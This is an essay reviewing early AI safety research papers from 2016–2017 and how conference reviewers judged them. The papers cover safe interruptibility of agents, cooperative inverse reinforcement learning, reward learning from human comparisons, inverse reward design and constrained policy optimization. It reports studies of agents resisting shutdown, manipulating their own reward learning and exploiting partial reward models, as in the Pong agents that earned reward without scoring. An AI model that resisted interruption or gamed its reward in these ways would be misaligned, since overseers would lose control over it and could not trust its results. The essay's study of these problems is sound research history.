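Some writers on superintelligence, including Nick Bostrom, had argued that a very capable agent may resist shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong wanted a counterexample, so they turned from simple tabular agents to one with unlimited computing power. The obvious candidate was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. But AIXI did not meet their definition of safe interruptibility, because it can explore too little and never learn to act optimally.

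They used an agent by Tor Lattimore and Hutter instead. It goes through a fixed list of possible environments and follows the best policy for the first one that fits everything it has seen. Occasionally it acts at random for a while to rule out wrong environments. Orseau and Armstrong made these bursts more frequent, starting one at step *t* with a probability of roughly 1/(2√*t*) instead of 1/*t*, which leaves enough exploration even if the agent obeys almost every interruption. They proved that this agent is safely interruptible in the weaker sense in every deterministic computable environment. If it settles on a wrong environment and loses reward as a result, it will eventually explore for long enough without an interruption to discover the mistake.

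The theorem shows that intelligence alone does not make an agent resist shutdown. But no computer could run the agent it describes, and that agent accepts interruptions because it plans as if they will not happen. Soares and colleagues had considered much the same trait a failure, because such an agent does not prepare for shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong raised a similar problem at the end of their paper. A robot that people switch off at 2 a.m. every night should finish or secure its work beforehand, and they thought this might need a completely different solution. They also did not know whether every learning algorithm could be made safely interruptible, and named methods that search directly for a policy as a doubtful case.

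### What suited these papers to UAI

*Safely Interruptible Agents* contains no experiments. Two other theoretical papers at UAI 2016 came from the same circle of researchers. Jan Leike wrote *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* with Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI. An agent that uses Bayes' rule to predict other agents can succeed only if it initially assigns some probability to their actual behavior. This is hard when the others are predicting it in the same way, because each agent's beliefs must then cover agents as complex as itself. Leike and his co-authors constructed a set of policies large enough to include the policies of agents that reason about that set.

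Leike also wrote *Thompson Sampling Is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* with Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The paper proves that the agent's expected performance approaches the optimum in environments far more general than MDPs. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) counted the interruptibility and grain of truth papers as safety papers. Only the interruptibility paper is a safety paper by its stated aim, since the grain of truth and Thompson sampling papers are about prediction and learning in general.

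UAI's reviews are not public, so any explanation of why it accepted these papers is a guess. The conference covers reasoning and decisions under uncertainty, and whether a learner converges to the best policy is clearly within that scope. Orseau and Armstrong also applied their new definition to two well-known algorithms, reached a positive result for one and a simple fix for the other, and based their proofs on convergence theorems from 1994 and 2000. Reviewers therefore had familiar material to check and did not need an opinion about superintelligence to judge it. NIPS also accepted such work, including a sequel the next year that also had no experiments.

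### The sequel with several agents

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when several agents learn at once. They imagined two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. The cars learn to arrive quickly and to keep their distance. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to if Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. It loses a little reward by doing so, but Adam stops braking. Adam still has full control of his car, but he will be afraid to brake even if the road turns icy. Bob never interrupts his own car, so it learns to follow too closely entirely from the interruptions to Adam's.

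The single-agent definition compares a policy with the best possible one. With several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and learning may never converge. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore apply their condition to each learning step. The agents must keep trying every action in every state, and the probability of any particular update, given the current value tables, state and action, must not depend on θ, the chance that an agent obeys an interruption.

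Q-learning meets this condition if every agent sees what all the others do and keeps a separate value for each combination of actions. The number of combinations grows very fast with the number of agents, so in many practical systems each agent learns only about its own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that such agents can fail the condition even in a tiny game where two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1 but picks at random a fifth of the time. If the first agent plays 0, the two match 10 per cent of the time. If an operator then forces the second agent to play 1 on nine steps out of ten, they match only 1 per cent of the time. The first agent cannot see why, so it learns that playing 0 rarely earns a point.

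Their remedy is to tell every agent whenever any agent is interrupted, and to have all of them discard that step. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that discarding interrupted experience was likely to bias learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues agreed that it could. If people interrupted a robot only when it arrived in one particular room, deleting those steps would remove the room from the robot's experience. But in their model an interruption does not depend on how the step turns out, and they use this in an appendix lemma to show that the remaining steps are an unbiased sample.

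NIPS published three reviews of the paper. One reviewer liked the ideas and the car example but found a missing condition in the proof of that lemma and thought the step failed without it. This was a serious objection, because the result for agents that see only their own actions depends on the lemma. The lemma looks recoverable, since on a step without interruptions the other agents follow their own policies, whatever θ is. Another reviewer thought the paper covered "a very limited setting", because it dealt only with tables of values, when most applications use neural networks, and left out on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa. This reviewer also asked for experiments, if only on synthetic problems. The third, who was not an expert in the area, considered the theory sound and the problem important, and wanted NIPS to publish the paper.

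### Value alignment as a game for two

The main conference at NIPS 2016 accepted a more ambitious paper by a Berkeley group, with the Future of Life Institute among its funders. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a formal definition of the value alignment problem. It used coffee to illustrate two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that watches someone every morning may correctly infer a desire for coffee, but it should not end up wanting coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the person's reward the robot's goal. Second, the robot only watches, whereas a person who wants a useful robot would show it where the spare coffee is and explain what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate, and the robot would ask what the steam button does.

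Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game between a human, H, and a robot, R. It resembles an MDP with two players:

1. The game starts in a state *s*, together with a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. (This θ has nothing to do with the θ in the interruption operator.) Only the human sees θ, but both players know how likely each possible value is.
2. At each step both players see the state and choose actions, *a*^H and *a*^R.
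3. Both receive the same reward, R(*s*, *a*^H, *a*^R; θ), and see what the other did. The state then changes and the next step begins.

The robot seeks a high reward but does not know what earns one, so it has a reason to learn about θ. The human gains if the robot learns, so she has a reason to teach. The rules therefore do not need to include teaching or learning as separate goals. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), a follow-up, identifies this incentive to behave informatively as what makes the method cooperative.

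Finding the best pair of strategies is easier in CIRL than in general games where two players share a goal but see different things. In those games, each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen, and the worst-case computing time grows doubly exponentially. In CIRL, the only private information is θ, which the human knows and the robot does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a coordinator who sees whatever both players can see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that specifies an action for each possible θ. The human applies the rule to the actual θ, and the coordinator learns something about θ from her action.

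This turns the game into a problem for one decision-maker, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state. The hidden state consists of the state of the world and θ. The players can therefore play optimally without using the full history. They need only the current state and the robot's current beliefs about θ, plus θ itself for the human.

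The number of possible rules remains a problem because it grows exponentially with the number of values θ can take. If the human has four actions and θ can take ten values, the coordinator must choose among 4¹⁰, or about a million, rules at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues), which ICML accepted in 2018, removed this exponential growth. Because the human already knows θ, the method can find her best action for each value separately instead of comparing whole rules. It also works for humans who do not act perfectly rationally. The 2016 paper thus gave later authors a problem and a baseline, which *Corrigibility* had not done in the same way.

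### Paperclips, staples and the value of a bad demonstration

Most research on inverse reinforcement learning assumed an expert demonstrator, who acts as well as possible and takes no account of the robot watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such demonstrations can be the wrong way to teach. In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

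Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. An expert demonstrator makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot concludes only that θ is below 0.5. Its best guess is the average, 0.25, which would make 90 staples worth 67.5 and 50 of each worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. They are worth only 45.9 to the human, who would have preferred 50 of each.

She can get them by making one of each herself. An expert would do that only if θ were exactly 0.5, so the robot makes 50 of each. She gives up 0.02 in her own turn and gains 4.1 in the robot's. The totals for a few values of θ are:

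| θ | Two staples, then 90 staples | One of each, then 50 of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | **64.4** | 51.0 |
| 0.45 | 50.6 | **51.0** |
| 0.49 | 46.9 | **51.0** |

The first option is worth 92(1 − θ) and the second is always worth 51, so the human should switch when θ passes 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, she should switch to paperclips above 51/92, or about 0.554. The robot's best choices stay the same even when it accounts for this teaching, so each strategy is a best response to the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to break the expert assumption on purpose.

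One reviewer called the example a "coffee supplier" example, but in a later version of the paper it concerns paperclips and staples, and coffee supplies appear only in the introduction. The example may have changed after review, or the reviewer may have confused the two passages. Its structure was probably the same, because the reviewer also noticed that the human and the robot had different actions to choose from. The reviews quote none of the figures, so it is unclear whether those changed.

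That reviewer asked whether the result depended on the human and the robot having different actions available, and in this example it does. If both had the same three options and one turn each, the robot could copy an expert, and the human would have no reason to do anything but act as one. In the example, the robot learns poorly from expert behaviour because the human's own turn does not show it how to make the choice it faces.

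### The grid experiment

The experiment tested the same idea in a setting where the human and the robot had the same moves. A simulated human steered the robot around a grid, starting from the middle, while the robot watched. Then the robot started from a random square and steered itself. The value of each square depended on 3 or 10 features, each of which was strongest around one point and faded with distance. Both players knew where these points were, but only the human knew how much each feature was worth, and some had negative values.

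The robot used an existing method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, to estimate the values from the demonstration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of demonstrating. The expert simply collected as much reward as possible. The instructive demonstrator chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) adds up the features along the path, so the first term is the reward. The vector φ_θ holds the feature totals that the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the true θ. The second term therefore penalises a path that would give the robot a false impression, and η sets the size of the penalty. In an illustrated example with two good areas, the instructive path visits both, while the expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little about the other.

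The researchers tried both methods on 500 randomly chosen sets of values for each number of features. They measured how much reward the robot lost by not knowing the true values, and measured in two ways how far its estimate was from them. The instructive demonstrator did better on all three measures (*p* < 0.0001 for each). On the two measures of the estimate, its advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10. In a second experiment, they varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be, and the robot lost the least reward at intermediate levels. A robot that assumes the human acts randomly learns nothing from the demonstration, and one that assumes the human acts perfectly cannot distinguish between the many sets of values that lead to the same perfect path.

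The experiment shows that a program can use information about how a learning algorithm works to teach it better than an expert can. No people took part, so it does not show that people would teach this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a related gap in the theory. The best pair of strategies assumes that the human and the robot can agree on a plan in advance, but nobody can program the human to follow one.

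### Four reviews of one accepted paper

Four people reviewed *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) for NIPS. Each said they understood the paper reasonably well, and none was enthusiastic throughout.

The reviewer who asked about the different actions found the work novel but wanted experiments with real data before believing the model was useful in practice. Another reviewer, whose opinion was "quite mixed", liked the general framework and the insight about teaching but thought the theory straightforward and some of the proofs "a bit hand wavy". This reviewer also asked whether the grid result arose only because the robot saw a single demonstration. That was a good question, since an expert who started from several places might have revealed both good areas.

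The third reviewer did not find the theorems particularly deep and thought the paper's value depended on how realistic and important the new model was. The reviewer said it might have practical impact and asked for more real-life examples, starting much earlier in the paper.

The harshest review called the contribution doubtful in both technical quality and novelty, and challenged two proofs. The first, that the game reduces to a POMDP, relies on the robot being able to work out what the coordinator would do. The reviewer objected that the coordinator also chooses a rule for the human. But the coordinator uses only information that the robot also has, so the robot can work out the whole rule, which covers every possible θ, without knowing the actual θ. The proof is terse, but this objection does not refute it. The reviewer also called the proof about expert demonstrations mathematically unsound,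 without saying where it went wrong. That theorem claims only that some game exists in which expert behaviour is not the best way to teach, and the office supplies example is such a game, at least in the later version.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues seem to have revised the paper lightly. The later version keeps the sentence about the coordinator that the reviewer objected to. It also still doesn't define a symbol that two reviewers had asked about, and it keeps a misprint in the reference list that another reviewer had pointed out.

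NIPS therefore accepted a paper that opened with the need to align machines' values with people's, though it had no real-world data and two reviewers found its theory easy or shallow. That year's review form scored potential impact separately from technical quality, which may have helped a paper whose main strength was a new model, but the published reviews include no scores to confirm this. The acceptance is also weak evidence that reviewers cared about alignment, since none of the four discussed it. They treated the paper as a contribution to learning from demonstrations and to cooperation between people and robots, and it contained the usual things for them to assess: a generalisation of a known method, some theorems and a comparison with a baseline. Another committee might well have rejected the paper, if the NIPS 2014 experiment is a guide.

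### The rest of NIPS 2016

Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, picked out six papers from the conference as relevant to long-term safety. Only two of them, the CIRL paper and one by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, were among the main programme's 568 papers. The second presented an algorithm that lets an agent explore an unknown environment without entering situations it cannot leave. Her selection was not a full count, but it suggests that the main conference contained little safety work.

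The other four were workshop papers, three of them at Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. Armstrong and Leike studied whether an agent that learns its reward function while acting on that function has a reason to manipulate the learning. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell used a variant of CIRL called the off-switch game to examine drawbacks of making robots too compliant. Lipton and colleagues gave an agent an "intrinsic fear" of states that tend to come shortly before a catastrophe, because agents that learn with neural networks can forget old disasters and repeat them. Krakovna noticed that most of the papers on her list concerned inverse reinforcement learning, and hoped for more variety the following year.

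The fourth workshop paper, by Chelsea Finn and colleagues, addressed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, one of the projects *Concrete Problems* had proposed six months earlier. Their agent first learned in settings with a reward signal. It then treated its successful behaviour there as an expert demonstration, inferred a reward function from it, and used that function to keep learning in settings without a reward signal. ICLR accepted the paper for its 2017 conference.

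## 2017: Human preferences and inverse reward design at NIPS

NIPS 2017, held in Long Beach, California, accepted two main-programme papers on what to do when nobody can write the right reward function. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" replaced the written function with people's judgements of the agent's behaviour. "Inverse Reward Design" kept the written function but had the robot treat it as evidence of what its designer wanted.

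### Learning a reward function from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither define nor demonstrate, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) based a training method on this ability. A robot that scrambles eggs, for example, would need a reward function that turns its sensor readings into a score for the eggs, and it is not clear how to write one. Inverse reinforcement learning needs a demonstration, which is hard to give if the robot's body moves nothing like a person's. The team came from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, and two of its members, Christiano and Amodei, had helped to write *Concrete Problems*.

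A person could in principle score everything an agent does, but an agent that learns with neural networks may need thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues trained a second neural network to predict the person's judgements, and the agent learned from those predictions. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more predicted reward.
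2. The software picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. The reward network trains on all the comparisons so far, and the agent uses the updated predictions.

The reward network gives a number to each step of a clip. If the numbers add up to R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

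P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 points gives 88 per cent. The longer preprint of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* compares this with chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

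The network learns by reducing a loss, which it sums over all the comparisons:

loss = −Σ (μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln P₂)

Here P₂ is 1 − P₁. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0, and for a tie both are ½. When the first clip's predicted reward is 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13 if the person prefers that clip and 2.13 if the person prefers the other one. Training therefore raises the predicted reward for what happens in the preferred clips and lowers it for what happens in the rejected ones.

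People sometimes choose the wrong clip, and with this loss one mistake on an obvious pair could have a large effect. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5 and 95 per cent. They also trained several reward networks on different samples of the comparisons, averaged their predictions, and asked people about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. Selecting pairs by disagreement was only a rough way to find informative questions, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

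### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, which were already standard benchmarks and had known reward functions. They hid these functions from the agent, used them to score it, and compared it with an agent that had learned from the true reward. They also removed indirect clues about the task. For example, they blacked out the score on the Atari screen and no longer ended a robot's run when it fell over.

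Contractors gave most of the feedback. They read one or two sentences about each task and spent an average of three to five seconds on each pair of clips. In separate runs, a program gave the feedback instead, always choosing the clip with more true reward.

On the robot tasks, an agent trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on a task with a four-legged robot, where they were more useful. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which this robot stood upright, which helped it learn. Agents trained on 1,400 of the program's comparisons did slightly better on the robot tasks than agents trained on the true reward.

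The Atari games were harder. People made 5,500 comparisons for each game, and the results varied:

| Game | Compared with learning from the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close with 3,300 simulated comparisons |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Slower, but close in the end with simulated comparisons. With human ones, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Never equal, but much better than at the start |
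| Enduro | Better with human comparisons, because people gave credit for progress towards passing other cars |

Each human result comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five, so small differences between them mean little.

The abstract of Christiano and colleagues' paper has two versions, which give different figures for how much of the agent's experience people had to judge. The version on the conference's website, which lists the paper as a poster, gives about 0.1 per cent. The version printed with the paper gives less than 1 per cent. The Atari settings fit the second figure better, because 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, or 0.55 per cent of the 50 million steps for which an agent trained. The longer preprint gives estimated costs of about $36 for 5,000 comparisons, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 for computing, so needing even fewer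 comparisons would not have saved much money.

The method is most useful when no reward function exists. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do one backflip after another and land upright. Another robot learned to run on one leg after 800 comparisons, and an Enduro car learned to stay level with the traffic after about 1,300. The researchers gave this feedback themselves and could show the results only as videos, because there was no true score to report.

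In a further test, the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training. Some Pong agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies. The reward network had learned only part of the goal, so the agents could earn reward without scoring. People therefore need to keep judging new behaviour as the agent changes. Some of the same researchers worked on Atari games again in 2018, and AI companies later used comparisons of written answers to train chatbots.

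### "Little theory and no guarantees"

NIPS (2017) published three reviews of the paper, without scores or the rebuttal. One reviewer said that it contained "little theory and no guarantees" but wanted NIPS to accept it, because the problem was important, the experiments were well conducted, and the paper would probably attract a lot of attention. The reviewer also asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one.

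The other two reviewers saw little new in the paper. One wrote only a few sentences, calling the method a trivial extension of earlier work on preferences and saying it had involved no major difficulties. The second found the paper interesting, clear and technically sound but "rather incremental", because its main contribution seemed to be the use of neural networks on larger tasks.

This last reviewer also thought that an agent should always do worse learning from simulated comparisons than from the reward on which they were based. That is not generally true. A reward function can define a task correctly and still be hard to learn from, for example if it gives reward only at the end. A learned function can give credit earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to reward. The enthusiastic reviewer suggested much the same explanation, but Christiano and colleagues had not tested it, so the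 request for more analysis was fair. The proceedings version adds two other possible causes, the scale of the rewards and a setting that encourages exploration. The longer preprint does not mention these, so the reviewer may have prompted the addition.

Christiano and colleagues said that they followed the same basic approach to preference learning as work from 2012 and 2014, and that their key contribution was scaling it up. The earlier systems controlled robots with four degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and relied on hand-written features. The new system controlled robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and learned Atari games from the images on the screen. It used about a hundred times as many comparisons but less than ten times as much human time, because people judged short clips instead of whole runs.

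The familiar benchmarks let reviewers see how large this step was. None of the three complained about toy environments or asked for more realistic data, as reviewers of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning had the year before. But the scale of the experiments clearly persuaded only one reviewer, and the other two still thought the idea too close to earlier work. The experiments did not fully answer that objection, because the team did not test whether earlier preference-learning systems failed on the new tasks. Without scores or a meta-review, it is unclear whether the area chair sided with the enthusiastic reviewer or the other two gave passing scores despite their complaints.

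### A written reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) came from the Berkeley group that had proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where it can. She writes a reward function for this and tests it on maps of grass and dirt, where it works well. She does not think of lava, so her function does not penalise it, and the robot later drives into some.

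Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted the robot to infer what Alice could have meant, given the places she had in mind. They assumed that designers tend to choose a reward function that produces the behaviour they truly want in the training environment. Alice's choice is therefore evidence of how she values grass and dirt, but not lava.

In their model, a reward function is a list of weights, one for each feature of the world, such as grass or lava. Let *w̃* be the weights that Alice wrote and *w* a possible set of true weights. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals, such as the number of grass squares crossed, of a robot that follows *w̃* in the training environment. The robot's belief in *w* is then

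P(*w* | *w̃*) ∝ P(*w*) · exp(β *w*·φ̃) / Z(*w*)

P(*w*) is the robot's belief before it sees Alice's function. The product *w*·φ̃ measures how good the resulting behaviour is if *w* is correct, and β measures how good a designer the robot thinks Alice is. Z(*w*) adds up the same exponential for every function she could have written, so the robot compares her choice with the alternatives.

Suppose that Alice could have written only two reward functions. In training, the first keeps the robot off the grass and the second sends it across two squares of grass, but its behaviour is otherwise the same. She writes the first, and β is 1. If each square of grass is worth −1 to her, the two behaviours are worth 0 and −2, so the probability that she would write the first function was 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88 per cent. If each square is worth +1, the probability was 12 per cent. A robot that initially assigned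 equal probability to these two values now assigns a probability of 88 per cent to Alice disliking grass.

There is no lava in training, so the robot does not cross any under either reward function. Alice was therefore equally likely to write the first function whether she hates lava, likes it or does not care, so the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was before.

Z(*w*) is hard to compute because the robot has to work out how it would behave under every function Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried approximating it with a random sample of those functions. They also tried treating the robot's behaviour under Alice's function as a set of expert demonstrations and applying ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In this second method, a larger β corresponds to more demonstrations.

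### Planning for the worst case

Being uncertain is not enough to keep the robot off the lava. Suppose that lava replaces the flower bed in the earlier garden example, where the direct route scored 8 and the detour scored 6. The robot thinks that crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 points:

| Value of crossing the lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −2 | 6 |
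| 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 18 | 6 |
| Average | **8** | 6 |
| Worst case | −2 | **6** |

A robot that maximises its average score still crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample reward functions from its beliefs and choose the route that does best in the worst case, which is the detour around the lava. The disadvantage is that the robot would also detour around a pot of gold. The researchers thought it should eventually ask its designer about such cases.

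Worst-case planning also required the researchers to choose a common zero point for the reward functions. Adding 100 points to every route under one function does not change which route that function favours, but it can change which function gives the worst case. Of the three zero points they tried, the average behaviour from the training environment worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

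They tested the method in Lavaland, a set of small grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and about 5 per cent of each test map was lava. The researchers measured how often the robot entered lava, compared with a robot that took the written function literally. There were four versions:

- The robot can identify lava, but the designer has not given it a meaningful value.
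- Two sensors agree in training but not on lava, which one mistakes for grass and the other for the target.
- The robot sees only a list of 50 numbers for each square, and nothing identifies lava.
- A classifier first labels each square as dirt, grass or target, although some of the squares are lava.

The robot entered lava less often with inverse reward design than when it followed the reward function literally, including in the version with raw numbers. All the methods did much worse with the classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target. The results show that the inference can work when the true reward is a weighted sum of features that the robot can observe, but the experiments did not test it with real designers, because no person wrote any of the reward functions. In the first two versions, the researchers picked them at random. The model also assumes that designers' mistakes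 are random, while real designers may repeat the same mistake.

### A score changed after the rebuttal

NIPS (2017) also published three reviews of this paper. One reviewer recommended acceptance, calling it "novel, thought-provoking" and elegant, and said that it offered useful new perspectives on the value alignment problem, a subject that none of the four reviewers of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning had discussed. The reviewer thought the toy environments were suitable for illustration but wanted to see a real-world task with a reward function from a person.

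A second reviewer liked the idea but could not follow the mathematics, and feared "substantial confusion here at the core idea of the whole paper". The dispute was about Z(*w*). Bayes' rule normally requires dividing by a sum over all the possible true rewards, and the reviewer did not see why "Inverse Reward Design" summed over the reward functions that the designer might have written. The calculation involves both sums. The first is the same for every *w*, so it does not affect the comparison between them. The second varies with *w*, and in the grass example this variation makes Alice's choice informative. The paper appears to have been correct but unclear, and the reviewer suspected that the notation was causing the confusion.

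The reviewer later added a note that the rebuttal had clarified the section and that the score had changed accordingly. The page does not show either score, but the change was presumably upwards. This was unusual, since Shah and colleagues had found that scores at NIPS 2016 moved little after rebuttals. The score probably changed because the objection was a misunderstanding that an explanation could fix. A request for real-world experiments would have been much harder to satisfy in a week.

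The third reviewer found the paper well written and the problem relevant to the real world, but thought the illustration of reward hacking was confusing and asked whether one of the assumptions was necessary. The reviewer counted three approximation methods, while a later version of the paper has two, so the text has changed since the review.

The conference page lists *Inverse Reward Design* as an oral presentation. According to NIPS's *opening remarks* (2017), the organisers accepted 679 of 3,240 submissions; Paper Copilot's count of accepted papers is 12 higher. They chose 40 papers for full talks, about one submission in 81, and 112 for short talks called spotlights. The other 527 received only posters. The paper on human preferences received a poster, although its experiments were much larger than the small-grid tests in *Inverse Reward Design*.

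### What each paper offered reviewers

Reviewers of the human preferences paper had to decide whether getting an old idea to work on much harder tasks counted as a new contribution. *Inverse Reward Design* posed a new problem but had only toy experiments, so its reviewers had to decide whether the problem was worth publishing without more realistic ones. Its reviews were more favorable. No reviewer called it incremental, and the one who most wanted a realistic test still recommended it.

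This suggests that a toy environment was not a serious obstacle if a paper also had a new problem, a clear formal definition and a baseline to beat, though two accepted papers are too few to establish a rule. *Inverse Reward Design* resembled a well-known type of research closely enough for reviewers to understand it, and one reviewer described it as an extension of inverse reinforcement learning.

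Reputation may also have played a part. Reviewers were not supposed to know who had written a paper, but 43 per cent of submissions were also online. NIPS accepted 29 per cent of those and 15 per cent of the others. Among the papers online, it accepted 35 per cent of those that reviewers had seen and 25 per cent of those they had not. But good researchers may be more likely to post their work, and the organisers said many explanations fitted the figures. Neither set of reviews shows whether the reviewers had recognised the authors.

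### Constrained policies at ICML

ICML 2017 accepted *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), a paper on safe exploration, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. The paper included both a guarantee and tests on simulated robots. Its agent has an ordinary reward function and a separate cost function with a limit. The owner of the garden robot, for instance, could limit how many flowers it crushes on average instead of deciding how many points a flower is worth.

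Their experiments showed why this could help. In one, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. The robot ignored the boundary when the penalty coefficient was 1, and when it was 5 the robot stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward. A designer who does not know the right value in advance may have to find it by trial and error, which is a poor way to make a real robot safe.

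Achiam and colleagues' algorithm changes the policy in small steps. At each step, it uses the agent's recent behaviour to estimate how a change would affect reward and cost, then looks for the change that increases reward most while keeping the estimated cost within the limit. If an earlier step has taken the cost over the limit and no such change is available, the algorithm makes a change aimed only at reducing cost.

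The estimates become less reliable as the new policy moves away from the old one, so the algorithm also limits the size of each step. Achiam and colleagues proved that, in the idealised version of the algorithm, the expected cost after a step is at most

*d* + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where *d* is the cost limit, δ is the maximum size of a step and γ is the discount factor. The last term, ε, is the largest amount by which the new policy's choice of action would change the expected future cost in any state.

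This bound can be very loose. If γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.01, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 1,400 times ε. The practical algorithm makes further approximations, so Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin by also counting the risk of entering an unsafe state soon. The guarantee is a reason to expect small steps to be fairly safe, but the evidence that the method works comes from the experiments.

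The experiments used three simulated bodies: a simple point, the four-legged robot and a humanoid. Besides the circle task, the point and the four-legged robot had to collect apples and avoid bombs. The method kept costs close to the limit in all the tests. An existing method, which adjusts its penalty gradually, was usually within the limit by the end of training but sometimes exceeded it earlier, when a real robot could already do damage. But the limit applied to the average cost, so an agent could stay within it and still sometimes hit a bomb. People also had to define what counted as unsafe, so the method did not address the problem that the two NIPS papers did. Without public reviews, it is unclear whether the theorem or the robot experiments mattered more in ICML's decision to accept the paper.

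### The rest of the year's safety programme

Krakovna reported on the conference again in the Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017). She thought that near-term safety was "now mainstream" and that long-term safety was slowly becoming so. She had ties to the work she described, as her institute had helped to fund *Inverse Reward Design*, and Christiano and colleagues thanked her for reading drafts of their paper. She selected four value alignment papers from the main programme, compared with two safety papers the year before. Neither selection was a full count, and four papers made up only 0.6 per cent of the programme.

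Three of the four were *Inverse Reward Design*, the human preferences paper, and the work on interrupting several agents at once. The fourth, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), considers an agent that performs a series of tasks for the same person. Each task has its own known reward, but the person also has lasting preferences that the agent cannot see. Whenever the agent's behavior surprises the person, the person demonstrates what they would have done.

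A robot can learn more about a person's preferences from a series of tasks than from a single task. In the garden example, the robot could not tell whether the owner would lose 3 points or 300 if it crushed the flowers. If it could set a task in which she would lose 50 extra points by going round them, her choice would narrow the range. Amin and colleagues proved that the agent makes only a limited number of mistakes if it can choose the tasks, and Krakovna noted that no such limit exists if it cannot. One of the reviews NIPS published praised the paper's "comprehensive theoretical treatment" of a new way to think about inverse reinforcement learning.

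Researchers presented more speculative work on 9 December at *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, a workshop that Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues organised around three challenges: learning complicated rewards from people, making systems reliable in unforeseen situations, and coping with users who make mistakes or leave things out. Krakovna described the workshop as a more long-term version of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, which ICML (2017) had hosted again that August. The talks included Leike's *Learning Reward Functions* (2017) and Owain Evans's *Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment* (2017).

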